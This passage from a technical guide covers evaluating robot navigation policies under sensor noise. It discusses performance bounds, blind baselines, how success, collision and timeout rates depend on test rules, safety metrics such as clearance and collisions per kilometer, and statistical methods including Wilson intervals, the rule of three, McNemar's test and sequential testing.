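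One of its examples has five squares in a row, with a goal on the third and lava on the fifth. The robot starts on a random square other than the lava and moves left or right. At each of five time steps it earns 1 on the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere, and it can't leave the goal or the lava. If the sensor reports squares purely at random, the calculated limit on average earnings is 3.5. A robot that ignores the sensor and always moves left, right, right reaches the goal from any start and earns 3.425 on average. The best possible policy for this sensor therefore earns between 3.425 and 3.5, so training could improve on left, right, right by at most 0.075.

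The calculation has to consider every sequence of commands. With three commands, ten steps allow 59,049 sequences, so the calculation is infeasible for an episode with hundreds of steps. The bound can also be loose, because it estimates the sensor's information for a robot that moves without feedback. Such a robot could be almost anywhere, so each reading seems to provide a lot of information. A well-controlled robot learns less from each reading because it stays close to where it should be.

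*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) uses this fact to tighten the limit. It works with a cost, such as the squared distance from a desired path, so the limit is now a lower bound. If a controller achieves an average cost J, it must keep the robot near the path, which caps the information that the sensor can supply. Under that cap, no controller can achieve a cost below some value Φ(J). A lower J lowers this cap and therefore raises Φ(J), so the best achievable cost can't be below the point where J = Φ(J), which can be found by bisection.

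In a simple one-dimensional problem with a known solution, the new limit reached over 80% of the true minimum cost at moderate noise. For a simulated car following a path, it stayed informative at every noise level, while a limit based on uncontrolled motion was uninformative. The method needs a mathematical model of the motion and the sensor, and its tightened form needs a cost that keeps growing with distance, which doesn't suit collisions in a building well. A tester could still apply it to part of the task, such as following the center line of a corridor, to check whether a given noise level allows enough accuracy for the available clearance.

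### When a flat curve means that the sensor hardly matters

With a perfect sensor, the robot in the lava example would go straight to the goal and earn an average reward of 4.1. Replacing that sensor with a random one lowers the reward by less than a fifth, as long as the robot switches to the blind sequence. A curve of its reward against sensor noise would look reassuringly flat, even though the sensor becomes useless. Real navigation tasks can also be partly solved without the sensor. In the tests by Steinmetz and colleagues, for example, a robot with no camera succeeded in 25.8% of episodes.

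*LookasideVLN* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a curve that may have this cause. A language model chooses each action for a simulated drone that follows written directions through a city. An episode succeeds if the drone stops within 20 m of the destination. The success rate was 14.7% without depth noise, 13.2% with σ = 5 m and 11.1% with σ = 20 m. The researchers call the system robust to noise up to 5 m and explain that it can still infer landmark directions from its camera images.

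The loss of 3.6 points under errors of 20 m is a quarter of the drone's successes. The system uses depth only to place landmarks in a stored map. An error in depth moves a landmark along the line of sight, so its direction from the place where the drone saw it stays correct. The map as a whole clearly matters. Without the language model's step-by-step reasoning, adding the graph of landmarks built from the map raised success from 2.4% to 13.8%. These figures don't show how much the measured distances contribute, because the graph also contains the landmarks' descriptions and directions.

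A blind version would measure this directly. It would place every landmark at the same typical distance, such as the median over all landmarks, and leave everything else unchanged. If it succeeded in about 11% of episodes, depth measurements with 20 m of noise would help no more than a fixed guess, and the curve would be flat mainly because the system barely needs them. If success fell to 3%, the system would be extracting useful information from very noisy depth, which would show that it is robust. Either way, the curve doesn't measure extrapolation, because Ning and colleagues didn't train the system, so it has no training range.

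For a learned policy, the tester should train the blind version without the sensor. Switching the sensor off only during the test gives the network an input it may never have received. In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, the SmallWorld network was trained without sensor dropout, so its large drop in performance without cameras and lidar reflects both missing information and unfamiliar input. A network trained without cameras or lidar might have learned to drive cautiously toward the goal, and its performance might have dropped less.

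## What success, collision and timeout rates show and what they hide

A robot that stops safely in front of a doorway and one that drives into the frame both count as failures in a success rate. Sensor noise can cause either failure, so the results should include how the failed episodes ended.

If N episodes produce N_S successes, N_C collisions and N_T timeouts, the three rates are

S = N_S/N, C = N_C/N and T = N_T/N.

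If an episode ends at the first collision, the success, collision and timeout rates sum to one, so any two of them give the third. The rates also depend on the goal radius, the time limit and what happens after a collision, and testers set these rules quite differently.

### How the rules change the rates

Steinmetz and colleagues counted a run as a success if the robot got within 0.2 m of the goal. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* allows its flying robot 1 m, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 m as typical for robots that follow written directions. Suppose a robot stops when its position estimate puts it at the goal, and the estimate has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ along each axis. It then stops within a distance r of the true goal with probability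 1 − exp(−r²/(2σ²)).

| Position error σ | r = 0.2 m | r = 0.5 m | r = 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 m | 20% | 75% | 99.6% |

The robot drives identically in all three columns, but tripling the error lowers the success rate by 66 percentage points with the smallest radius and by almost nothing with the largest.

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends a default radius of twice the robot's width, or 1.2 m for the example robot. It also recommends measuring the distance to the goal along the shortest drivable path, because a robot can be close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. Finally, it recommends that the robot signal when it has arrived. Without that signal, a robot can succeed by entering the goal area by chance, as the drones with a position bias may have done. If a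 policy has no arrival command, the tester can require the robot to stay inside the radius for a second or two.

A longer time limit turns timeouts into successes and collisions. A robot driving with noisy sensors might have a 10% chance of reaching the goal and a 5% chance of hitting something in every 10 seconds. With a 30-second limit, it succeeds in 26% of episodes, collides in 13% and times out in 61%. With a 120-second limit, the same robot succeeds in 57%, collides in 29% and times out in 14%. Both the success rate and the collision rate more than double, so results from tests with different time limits aren't comparable.

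If a contact doesn't end the episode, one episode can count as both a success and a collision. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm could pass through a pillar to reach its goal, and the success rate stayed near 100% even for a policy that collided in 80% of episodes. The paper therefore reports a safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm reaches the goal without any contact.

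Success rates also depend on how the simulator handles contact. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) compared agents that could slide along an obstacle after touching it with the same agents when contact blocked them. Depending on the agent, they got stuck in 4–6% of episodes with sliding and 43–71% without it. Many of the successes had evidently relied on sliding. A real robot pressed against a door frame may not slide, so it is more cautious to test with contact that blocks the robot or ends the episode.

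Training and testing can treat collisions differently. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let simulated lidar robots continue after a first collision during training so that they could retry difficult passages. In the tests, any collision ended the episode as a failure. A tester who reuses the training code to evaluate such a policy could therefore count runs with a collision as successes.

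### Judging outcomes from the true state

Extra sensor noise should change the policy's input without affecting how its runs are scored. It can affect the scoring if the code that detects collisions reads the same noisy sensor. Wisniewski and colleagues found this problem in the navigation simulator they adapted for their 2024 benchmark. The original code inferred collisions from the lidar, so added noise could have made it record collisions that never happened. They replaced this check with a flag that the simulator raises when two objects touch.

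This error can be large for the example robot. Suppose the code records a collision whenever a reading falls below the robot's radius of 0.30 m, and the robot keeps to the middle of its 1.00 m corridor. The two beams that point straight at the walls should read 0.50 m. At σ = 0.05 m, those beams trigger a false collision in about 0.6% of 100-step episodes. At σ = 0.10 m, they do so in 99%, so the success rate would collapse at the training edge even if the robot drove perfectly.

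A bias can cause the opposite mistake. If every distance reading is 0.20 m too long, the code reports no collision even when the robot scrapes along the wall.

Measuring success needs the same care when the noise affects the position estimate. *ERA* (2026) tested a system that searches buildings for objects, and let errors in its estimated position build up over each episode. At the highest noise level, the estimate was off by an average of 0.96 m at the end of an episode. The researchers judged success from the true positions, and the success rate, measured over 1,000 episodes, fell only from 70.1% to 66.9%. If they had used the robot's own estimate, an error of nearly a meter could have caused failures to be counted as successes and vice versa.

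In simulation, two ways of detecting contact can give very different collision rates. *Successful but Unsafe* compared the physics engine's contact flag with a substitute based on how far the agent had moved. For one agent, the rate of successes that included a collision was 41.7% by the flag and 6.4% by the substitute, which missed contacts that let the agent keep sliding. A report should therefore state which detector was used as well as the collision rule.

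### Two policies that swap places

Wisniewski and colleagues' results show why collision and timeout rates need to be reported separately. Their simulated robot drove through a 10 m by 10 m maze using 20 lidar readings, and it always received the exact distance and direction to the goal. At the start of an episode, the simulator placed a square zone, 3, 5 or 7 m wide, at random. Inside the zone, every lidar reading was corrupted by strong Gaussian noise, which the paper describes as ranging from 0 to 5 m. Some episodes had no zone.

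The levels in this test differ in the size of the noisy area, but the noise inside it is equally strong at each level. A 7 m zone covers up to 49% of the maze and a 3 m zone up to 9%. Every zone is outside the training range of a policy trained without noise. If a policy was trained with 3 m zones, larger zones only expose it to the same noise over a wider area.

The researchers trained policies with two learning algorithms, PPO and TD3. For two of the PPO policies, they plotted the paths of 100 episodes and counted the outcomes.

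| PPO policy | Zone in the test | Successes | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | None | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Trained without noise | 7 m | 26 | 24 | About 50 |
| Trained with 3 m zones | None | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Trained with 3 m zones | 7 m | 49 | 51 | 0 |

In the 7 m zone, the policy trained with noise succeeded more often than the policy trained without it (49% against 26%), but it also collided more often (51% against 24%). Adding noise raised the collision rate of the policy trained without it only from 21% to 24%, so the collision rate alone would not have revealed the loss of 53 successes.

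Most of the difference comes from the timeouts. When the policy trained without noise finished an episode, it crashed 24 times out of 50, about as often as the other policy's 51 out of 100. Training with noise seems to have taught the robot to keep going where the first policy stalled, but not to avoid obstacles it couldn't sense. Roughly half of the extra attempts ended in a crash. The first policy hadn't learned to be careful either. Wisniewski and colleagues think it stalled because the noisy readings were unlike any it had seen in training. Its low collision rate was therefore an accident of how it extrapolated, and another kind of noise could have made it speed up.

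The reward explains why training favored pressing on. The robot earned +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −1/50 for every other step, with a limit of 50 steps. A robot that stands still until time runs out collects 50 penalties of 1/50, or −1 in total, exactly the penalty for a crash. Suppose that driving on blindly for 20 steps leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a crash. The expected total is

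p − (1 − p) − 19/50 = 2p − 1.38,

which is better than −1 whenever p exceeds 0.19 (ignoring the discount that the algorithm applies to later rewards). A one in five chance of arriving is then enough to make blind driving the better choice. If a crash had cost 5 instead of 1, p would have had to exceed 0.73.

Which policy is preferable depends on how harmful a collision is at the site. Suppose an arrival counts as 1, a timeout as 0 and a collision as −k. The policy trained without noise scores 26 − 24k over its 100 episodes, and the other scores 49 − 51k. The scores are equal at k ≈ 0.85, and above that the policy trained without noise, which stalls more, is better. The value of k might be below 0.85 for a robot that bumps into cardboard boxes, but it would be far higher for one that shares a corridor with patients. Wisniewski and colleagues call the riskier behavior unacceptable where safety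 is critical.

These counts come from single runs of 100 episodes. Over five such runs, the policy trained without noise averaged a 35.2% success rate in the 7 m zone, and the one trained with 3 m zones averaged 54.0%. The ranking by success is the same as in the single runs, but the gap is smaller.

The pattern didn't hold for TD3, although the reward and the zones were the same. The TD3 policy trained without noise succeeded in 87.2% of episodes in the clean maze and 51.4% with a 7 m zone, which is close to the best PPO result for that zone size. The TD3 policy trained with 3 m zones did worse at every zone size and also in the clean maze, where it succeeded in 69.6% of episodes. Training with noise therefore doesn't reliably raise the success rate, even when the reward favors taking risks. The paper breaks down the outcomes only for PPO, so we can't tell whether TD3's failures were mostly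 crashes or timeouts.

In another of their tests, PPO policies steering by camera had to reach a goal in the middle of a map without obstacles, and the camera went black within a 3 m zone around the goal. The policy trained without blackouts reached the goal 5 times in 100, compared with 75 for the policy trained with them. That second policy's success was close to luck, because it drove in circles inside the zone until it ran into the goal. The same behavior would have scored much lower if the zone had contained obstacles or if the robot had to signal its arrival.

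Success and collision rates can also rank policies differently without extra noise. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* compared two reduced versions of its policy. The first succeeded in 76% of episodes, crashed in 12% and timed out in 12%. The second succeeded in 66%, crashed in 10% and timed out in 24%.

Some summary scores hide this difference. Wang and colleagues give each successful episode a score of 1 − 2t/t_max, where t is the number of steps used and t_max is the limit, and every other episode a score of −1. A timeout therefore scores the same as a crash, as in the reward above, and so does a success on the last allowed step.

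### A planner that stops when it isn't sure

A system can avoid collisions by not moving. Korchi and Waga's *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) tests a planner designed to do this. The planner isn't a learned policy, but its stress test results raise the same problem of interpretation.

The simulated robot moves across a grid of 0.5 m cells, one cell at a time, and knows its own position exactly. In each scan, every visible cell returns a reading Z, which averages −1 if the cell is free and +1 if it is occupied, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The planner adds 2Z/σ² to a running total for that cell. Before each step, the total for every cell the robot would newly touch must be below a threshold. The threshold depends on the total collision risk the planner accepts, here 5%, divided among all cells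 of the map. For a map of 512 by 512 cells, the threshold is −15.5. If any of those totals is still too high after 32 scans from one spot, the robot stops and the mission ends.

The total for a free cell falls by an average of 2/σ² per scan, so a robot that starts with no evidence needs about 3 scans at σ = 0.6, 11 at σ = 1.2 and 17 at σ = 1.5. Individual cells can need many more, and one cell that stays uncertain is enough to end a mission.

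In the main test, with σ between 0.6 and 1.2, the planner completed all 324 missions without a collision. So did a simpler method that takes four scans at every position before moving. Korchi and Waga then ran 54 missions with σ = 1.5 and gave both methods that value. They ran another 54 with σ = 1.2 and a persistent bias in each cell.

| Condition | Method | Arrived | Collided | Stopped | No route found | Timed out |
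|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.5 | Sequential verification | 40 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.5 | Four scans | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent bias | Sequential verification | 0 | 0 | 52 | 2 | 0 |
| Persistent bias | Four scans | 30 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 3 |

Under the stronger noise, verification left 14 missions unfinished and showed no safety benefit, since the simpler method had no collisions either. Verification may still be safer, because a method with a small collision rate could go 54 missions without a collision.

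With persistent bias, the planner's collision rate of zero is almost meaningless, because the planner never completed a mission. If a bias makes a free cell look occupied, further scans repeat the error. The robot avoided collisions because it stopped before it got far enough to test the 5% limit on them. That limit no longer applies, because it assumes that errors are independent from scan to scan, and a bias in the other direction could make an occupied cell look free. The four-scan method completed 30 missions but had seven collisions. As with the two PPO policies, the better choice depends on how serious a collision would be.

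Results should also list deliberate stops separately from timeouts. A robot that recognizes it can't continue can call for help, whereas one that hesitates in front of a door until time runs out gives no warning. *Anchor-Free Hidden-Target Seeking via Certified Self-Calibration under Correlated Odometry* (2026) makes this distinction. Its system has to calibrate itself before it may start searching for a target. With 1 cm of noise per movement increment, it succeeded in 188 of 200 trials. With 2 cm, it refused to start in all 200, and the paper lists these trials as refusals. Reporting only the success rate would have made the drop from 94% to 0% look like a sudden loss of control.

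*IndustryNav* (2025) tests language models as navigators in simulated industrial sites. In one scene, a model had a collision rate of only 1.77% but never reached the goal.

### Collisions per kilometer

The collision rate counts a crash after 1 m and a crash after 50 m as one each. Dividing by the distance driven corrects for this:

collisions per km = 1000 · (c₁ + … + c_N) / (d₁ + … + d_N),

where cᵢ is the number of collisions in episode i and dᵢ the distance driven in meters. The sums run over all episodes, including the failed ones.

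Suppose two versions of the example robot each attempt 100 routes of 20 m at 0.5 m/s, with a time limit of 120 seconds. Version A completes 30 routes, stalls after 2 m on another 60 routes, and crashes after 3 m on the remaining 10. Version B completes 85 routes and crashes after 10 m on the other 15.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 10% | 15% |
| Distance driven | 750 m | 1,850 m |
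| Collisions per km | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| Operating time | 2.35 h | 1.03 h |
| Collisions per hour | 4.3 | 14.6 |

Version A looks safer by collision rate, but it crashes more often per kilometer. Dividing collisions by time makes it look safer again, because it spends two hours standing still, when it can hardly hit anything. A widely used formula in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) has this weakness because it divides collisions by time steps. Distance is a better denominator for a delivery robot, although a robot can lower its collision rate by circling in open space, which adds distance with little risk of collision. Comparing the distance driven with the length of the routes completed would reveal this.

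### Clearance and impact speed

A robot that passes a door frame with 1 cm to spare counts as a clean success. To detect such near misses, the tester can record the minimum clearance of each episode. For a disc-shaped robot, this is

d_min = min over t of (rₜ − R),

where rₜ is the true distance from the robot's center to the nearest obstacle at time t and R is the robot's radius.

Suppose two policies for the example robot both succeed in 95% of episodes at the training edge, but the first has a median minimum clearance of 12 cm and the second 3 cm. The success rates don't show that an additional steering error of 5 cm toward the obstacle would make the second policy collide in at least half of its episodes. Clearance can shrink well before the success rate falls, so it is a useful early warning at noise levels where hardly any episodes fail. The lowest clearances are worth checking as well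 as the median, because a few very close passes hardly affect the median.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) reports the share of time in which a robot intrudes on the space that people are about to occupy, and its average distance to the nearest person, counting only the moments of intrusion. Readers need both figures because a robot that makes one brief, very close pass can have a shorter average distance than one that intrudes constantly at a moderate distance.

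The collision rate also doesn't measure how hard the robot hits. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at 0.5 m/s has 25 times the energy of one at 0.1 m/s. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) records the speed at first contact and the number of control steps spent in contact. When the robot is near an obstacle, the paper also divides its speed by its distance from the obstacle, which distinguishes fast passes from slow ones at the same clearance. At 10 cm, a robot heading straight for the obstacle at 0.5 m/s would hit it in 0.2 seconds (a ratio of 5 per second), while one moving at 0.1 m/s would take a full second.

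This matters for noise tests because a policy may slow down in response to noise. Its collisions could then become much gentler while its collision rate stays the same and its success rate doesn't improve.

### Detours and hesitation

Noise can make a robot swerve or take a longer route without making it fail. Anderson and colleagues proposed a measure that includes this, success weighted by path length (SPL):

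SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Here Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches the goal in half of its episodes, always by the shortest path, has the same SPL of 0.5 as one that always reaches the goal but drives twice as far as necessary.

SPL can reverse a ranking by success rate. A policy that succeeds in 80% of episodes, on paths 1.6 times the shortest length, has an SPL of 0.80/1.6 = 0.50. A second policy that succeeds in only 60% of episodes, on paths 1.05 times the shortest length, scores higher, at 0.57, although it fails twice as often. SPL also gives zero to every failed episode, whether the robot crashed or waited until time ran out. It therefore belongs alongside the three rates in a test of robustness to noise and can't replace them.

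*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) also notes that a small detour lowers SPL more on a short route than on a long one, so SPL values aren't comparable between sets of routes with different lengths. This is another reason to use the same starts and goals at every noise level.

SPL also misses hesitation, because a robot that stands still or turns on the spot adds nothing to its path length. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticizes SPL for this and uses time instead. Suppose the example robot takes the shortest path, driving 20 m in 40 seconds, but also waits for 30 seconds in front of a doorway. Its SPL for that episode is 1, while dividing the 40 seconds it needed by the 70 it took gives 0.57. Hesitation isn't always a fault, since pausing to average readings may be the right response to noise, but a buyer who needs deliveries on time should know about it.

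Anderson and colleagues suggest also measuring the distance left to the goal at the end of an episode. This helps to explain timeouts because it distinguishes a robot that hovers just outside the goal radius from one that never left the start.

None of these measures requires extra episodes. At every step, the tester only has to save the robot's true position and speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the contact flag.

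### Averages over successful episodes

Studies often report average time or path length over successful episodes only, as *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* does for navigation time. Noise changes which episodes succeed, so the averages at two noise levels may come from different routes, even though excluding crashes seems sensible because a robot that crashed has no arrival time.

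Suppose the example robot drives ten routes. Without noise, it completes five short ones in 20 seconds each and five long ones in 60 seconds each, for an average of 40 seconds. With noise, it takes 25 seconds on each short route and fails on all the long ones. Its average time on completed routes falls to 25 seconds, so it seems faster even though it was slower on every route it completed. A real robot in *AVALON* (2026) showed such a drop, from 46.4 to 44.1 seconds, when added position noise reduced its successful runs from five out of five to three out of five.

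The average path lengths reported by Korchi and Waga may be misleading because they include only successful missions. In their main test, a plain shortest-path planner completed 88% of missions, and its path on those averaged 25.65 m. The four-scan method completed every mission, with an average of 28.02 m. The planner may have chosen shorter routes, but if it failed mostly on long missions, leaving them out would also have lowered its average.

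Averaging the number of steps over all episodes doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues report this average, regardless of how each episode ends, and treat a lower number as better, so a policy that crashed on its first step every time would get the best possible value.

A fairer comparison uses only the routes that the robot completed at both noise levels. In the example above, these are the five short routes, and the average correctly rises from 20 to 25 seconds. Korchi and Waga made such a comparison on a second set of maps, where one variant of their planner needed 50% fewer scans than the four-scan method over all 216 missions and 56% fewer over the 204 that both completed. This comparison leaves out the routes where noise reduced performance most, so the success rate is still needed alongside it.

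Another option is to plot the share of all episodes in which the robot has reached the goal by each time t. Failed episodes stay in the denominator. In the ten-route example, the robot has completed 50% of its routes after 30 seconds, both with and without noise. After 60 seconds, it has completed 100% without noise and still 50% with noise.

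## How many episodes and how many trained policies are needed

Suppose the example robot's true success rate at σ = 0.20 m is 70%. In a test of 20 episodes, chance alone could produce anywhere from 10 to 18 successes, so one tester might report 50% and another 90%. More episodes narrow this range, but they don't reduce the variation between training runs. Training the policy again with a different seed may produce a robot whose true rate is 60% or 75%. A tester therefore has to choose both the number of episodes and the number of trained policies.

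### The interval around a success rate

The Wilson interval is a range of true success rates that fit the observed result. For a success rate p̂ in n episodes, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of tests.

The common approximate confidence interval for a success rate, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable when a test has few episodes and a success rate near 0% or 100%. If five out of five episodes succeed, it gives 100% ± 0. The bootstrap that *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) uses for simulated robot tasks gives the same result, because it resamples at random from the observed episodes, which are all successes.

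The odometry test in *AVALON* shows how wide the intervals are in small tests. A four-legged robot travelled one 12.81 m office route five times at each of three levels of added position noise.

| Noise strength | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| 0.02 | 3 of 5 | 23–88% |
| 0.04 | 1 of 5 | 4–62% |

The top and bottom intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. If noise had no effect, the six successes would split between the two groups at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 by chance in 4.8% of cases. That is moderate evidence that the strongest noise made this robot fail more often, but correcting for the three possible comparisons between levels weakens it by raising the probability to about 14%.

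The data can't show whether noise at 0.02 did any harm, because a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would occur by chance 44% of the time. They also can't show where the decline starts or how steep it is. All 15 runs followed the same route, so even 500 more on that route would reveal nothing about others. The added error combined independent noise with a slowly wandering bias, so the runs can't show how much each contributed.

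In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) steered a guidewire through models of brain veins, with 250 simulated episodes and five physical runs per condition. In the hardest condition, the success rate was 42% in simulation and 40% (two of five) in the physical model. They warn against reading this as evidence that the two are equivalent. Five runs are too few to show equivalence, since the 95% Wilson interval for two successes in five is 12–77%.

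The interval narrows slowly as episodes are added. For a policy that succeeds in 80% of them, it is:

| Episodes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% |
| 50 | 67–89% |
| 100 | 71–87% |
| 500 | 76–83% |
| 1,000 | 77–82% |

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, runs 10 episodes per task and treats single-task results as coarse indicators. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about one task or for differences below 10 points. A hundred episodes are enough to estimate a rough success rate, but not to detect differences that small reliably. If the example robot's success rate truly drops from 80% at σ = 0.10 m to 70% at 0.20 m, a test with 100 separate episodes at each level has only a 37% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 290 episodes per level. Detecting the three-point gap between the tested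 and matched-noise policies at the edge of the training range, with the same 80% chance, would take about 2,600 episodes per policy.

Readers can't check any of this if a paper reports only percentages. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands state the number of trials behind a success rate. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend reporting the counts. When they tested policies on flipping and serving a pancake, one succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. Assuming beforehand that all success rates were equally likely, they calculated an 11% probability that the second policy is better. With the same percentages and ten times as many attempts, that probability would be close to zero.

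### When no collisions occur

If a policy's true collision rate is p, the chance that n episodes contain no collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Korchi and Waga's stress test with stronger noise had no collisions in 54 episodes, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 5.5%.

The same reasoning gives the number of episodes needed to support a claim with 95% confidence. If collisions occur, supporting the claim takes more episodes.

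| Claim | No collisions | One collision | Two collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 1% | 300 episodes | 475 | 630 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 3,000 episodes | 4,750 | 6,300 |

The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance. If they plan 300, see a collision and then continue to 475, the policy gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would have about one collision a day at a collision rate of 1% per delivery, and one every ten days at 0.1%. If each simulated episode takes one second to compute, 3,000 episodes take 50 minutes. On a real robot, at one minute per run, they would take 50 hours, so most claims about rare collisions will depend on simulation. The rule also works per kilometer. Driving d kilometers without a collision supports a rate below 3/d per kilometer. For example, 300 routes of 20 m without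 a collision support a rate below 0.5 per kilometer.

### The same routes for every policy

Testing policies under different conditions can reverse their ranking. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies on real robot arms, five times from each of the same five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs, and all the failures came from two of the arrangements. If the first policy had faced only the three easy arrangements and the second only the two hard ones, their success rates would have been 100% and 50%.

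Fixed starting conditions also reveal unplanned changes. After someone reorganized the laboratory, the first policy failed all eight new runs, although it had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from the same starting arrangements.

In simulation, a tester can give each policy identical conditions by reusing the same random seeds for the map, start and goal, as *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* did with 500 seeds. With the cameras off and the lidar on, the paper's own network, FLYNN-LiDAR, whose connections are modeled on a fruit fly's brain, succeeded in 323 of the 500 episodes. The MobileNet network succeeded in 283.

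Because the episodes match, each one has four possible outcomes. The paper gives only the p-value, but that value and the two totals fit the following table:

| | MobileNet succeeded | MobileNet failed |
|---|---|---|
| FLYNN-LiDAR succeeded | 229 | 94 |
| FLYNN-LiDAR failed | 54 | 123 |

In 352 episodes, both networks succeeded or both failed, which gives no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 148. If the networks were equally good, each of these episodes would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. With b = 94 and c = 54, the test statistic is

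(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 39² / 148 = 10.3,

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0013. In other words, a split this uneven would occur in about 0.13% of tests of equally good networks.

The researchers made 24 such comparisons, so they multiplied each p-value by 24 (the Bonferroni correction). The corrected p-value for this comparison was 0.032, still below the usual limit of 0.05. If the two totals had come from separate sets of 500 episodes, the p-value would have been about 0.01 before correction and 0.25 after. Pairing helped because the networks tended to fail in the same places. Both failed in 123 episodes, compared with about 77 expected if their failures had been unrelated. Without pairing, the same precision would have required about 820 episodes per network.

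A tester can pair the noise as well. For the example robot, each error is εᵢ,ₜ = σzᵢ,ₜ, so the simulator can use the same values of z at every noise level and change only σ. Raising σ from 0.10 to 0.20 m then exactly doubles every error, and no level gets an easier set of random draws than another. For dropout, the simulator can draw a number between 0 and 1 for each scan, reuse these numbers at every q, and discard a scan if its number is below q. Every scan lost at q = 0.1 is then also lost at q = 0.3.

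For this to work, the noise needs its own random number generator, restarted from a fixed seed for each episode. If the noise shares a generator with moving obstacles or with the policy, one extra draw shifts all later values. Pairing also becomes less effective during an episode, because two runs that have drifted apart receive the same errors in different places. (*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* used a noise-free lidar, so it had no lidar errors to pair.)

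Pairing is different from letting episodes affect each other. If the simulator doesn't reset the robot between goals, a position error from one episode carries over into the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does a series of jobs without resets, notes that treating jobs within one of its runs as independent would underestimate the uncertainty. It recommends counting whole runs or accounting for the dependence.

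### Stopping before the planned end

A tester may want to stop early when one policy is clearly better, or add episodes when the result is close. With an ordinary significance test, such as McNemar's, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. If two policies are equally good, checking after each of five equal batches of episodes raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

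Sequential tests allow repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called STEP. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false alarm, and STEP spreads that chance over the trials. It calculates in advance, for every possible pair of success counts, whether to continue or to stop and declare a winner.

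One example in the STEP paper resembles an extrapolation test. A robot arm had to clean up a spill with a familiar towel and mug, and again with unfamiliar ones. It succeeded in 80% of 50 runs with the familiar objects and 28% of 50 runs with the unfamiliar ones. STEP and two other sequential methods would have detected the difference after 7 to 14 runs per condition. But when an arm policy succeeded in 59% and 68% of runs with two different mixtures of distracting objects, none of the methods could detect a difference after 100 runs with each mixture. Sequential testing therefore saves most of the runs when a policy's success rate drops sharply, but very few when it drops slightly.

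In a later method, N-SCORE, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, replace success or failure with any score r between 0 and 1. A running total X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the tester multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and the method chooses ξ, between 0 and 1, from the earlier trials. If the new policy isn't better, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the tester can stop there and declare it better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight trials in a row in which only the new policy succeeded would be enough. The paper reports up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

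For a navigation policy, r could be the share of the route completed, so that failed episodes would count too. But a robot that drives 90% of the way and crashes would score higher than one that stops safely halfway, so the score needs a penalty for collisions. Both methods assume independent trials.

### Episodes and training seeds

All these methods measure particular policies. That is what a buyer needs, because the robot will run one fixed policy, which thousands of episodes can measure precisely. A developer who claims that a training method produces robust policies has to train several, because even a million episodes on one policy can't show how the next training run will turn out.

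Suppose the true success rates of policies from different training seeds have a standard deviation of τ around their average p. If a tester trains K policies and runs n independent episodes with each, the standard error of the measured average is

√(τ²/K + p(1 − p)/(Kn)).

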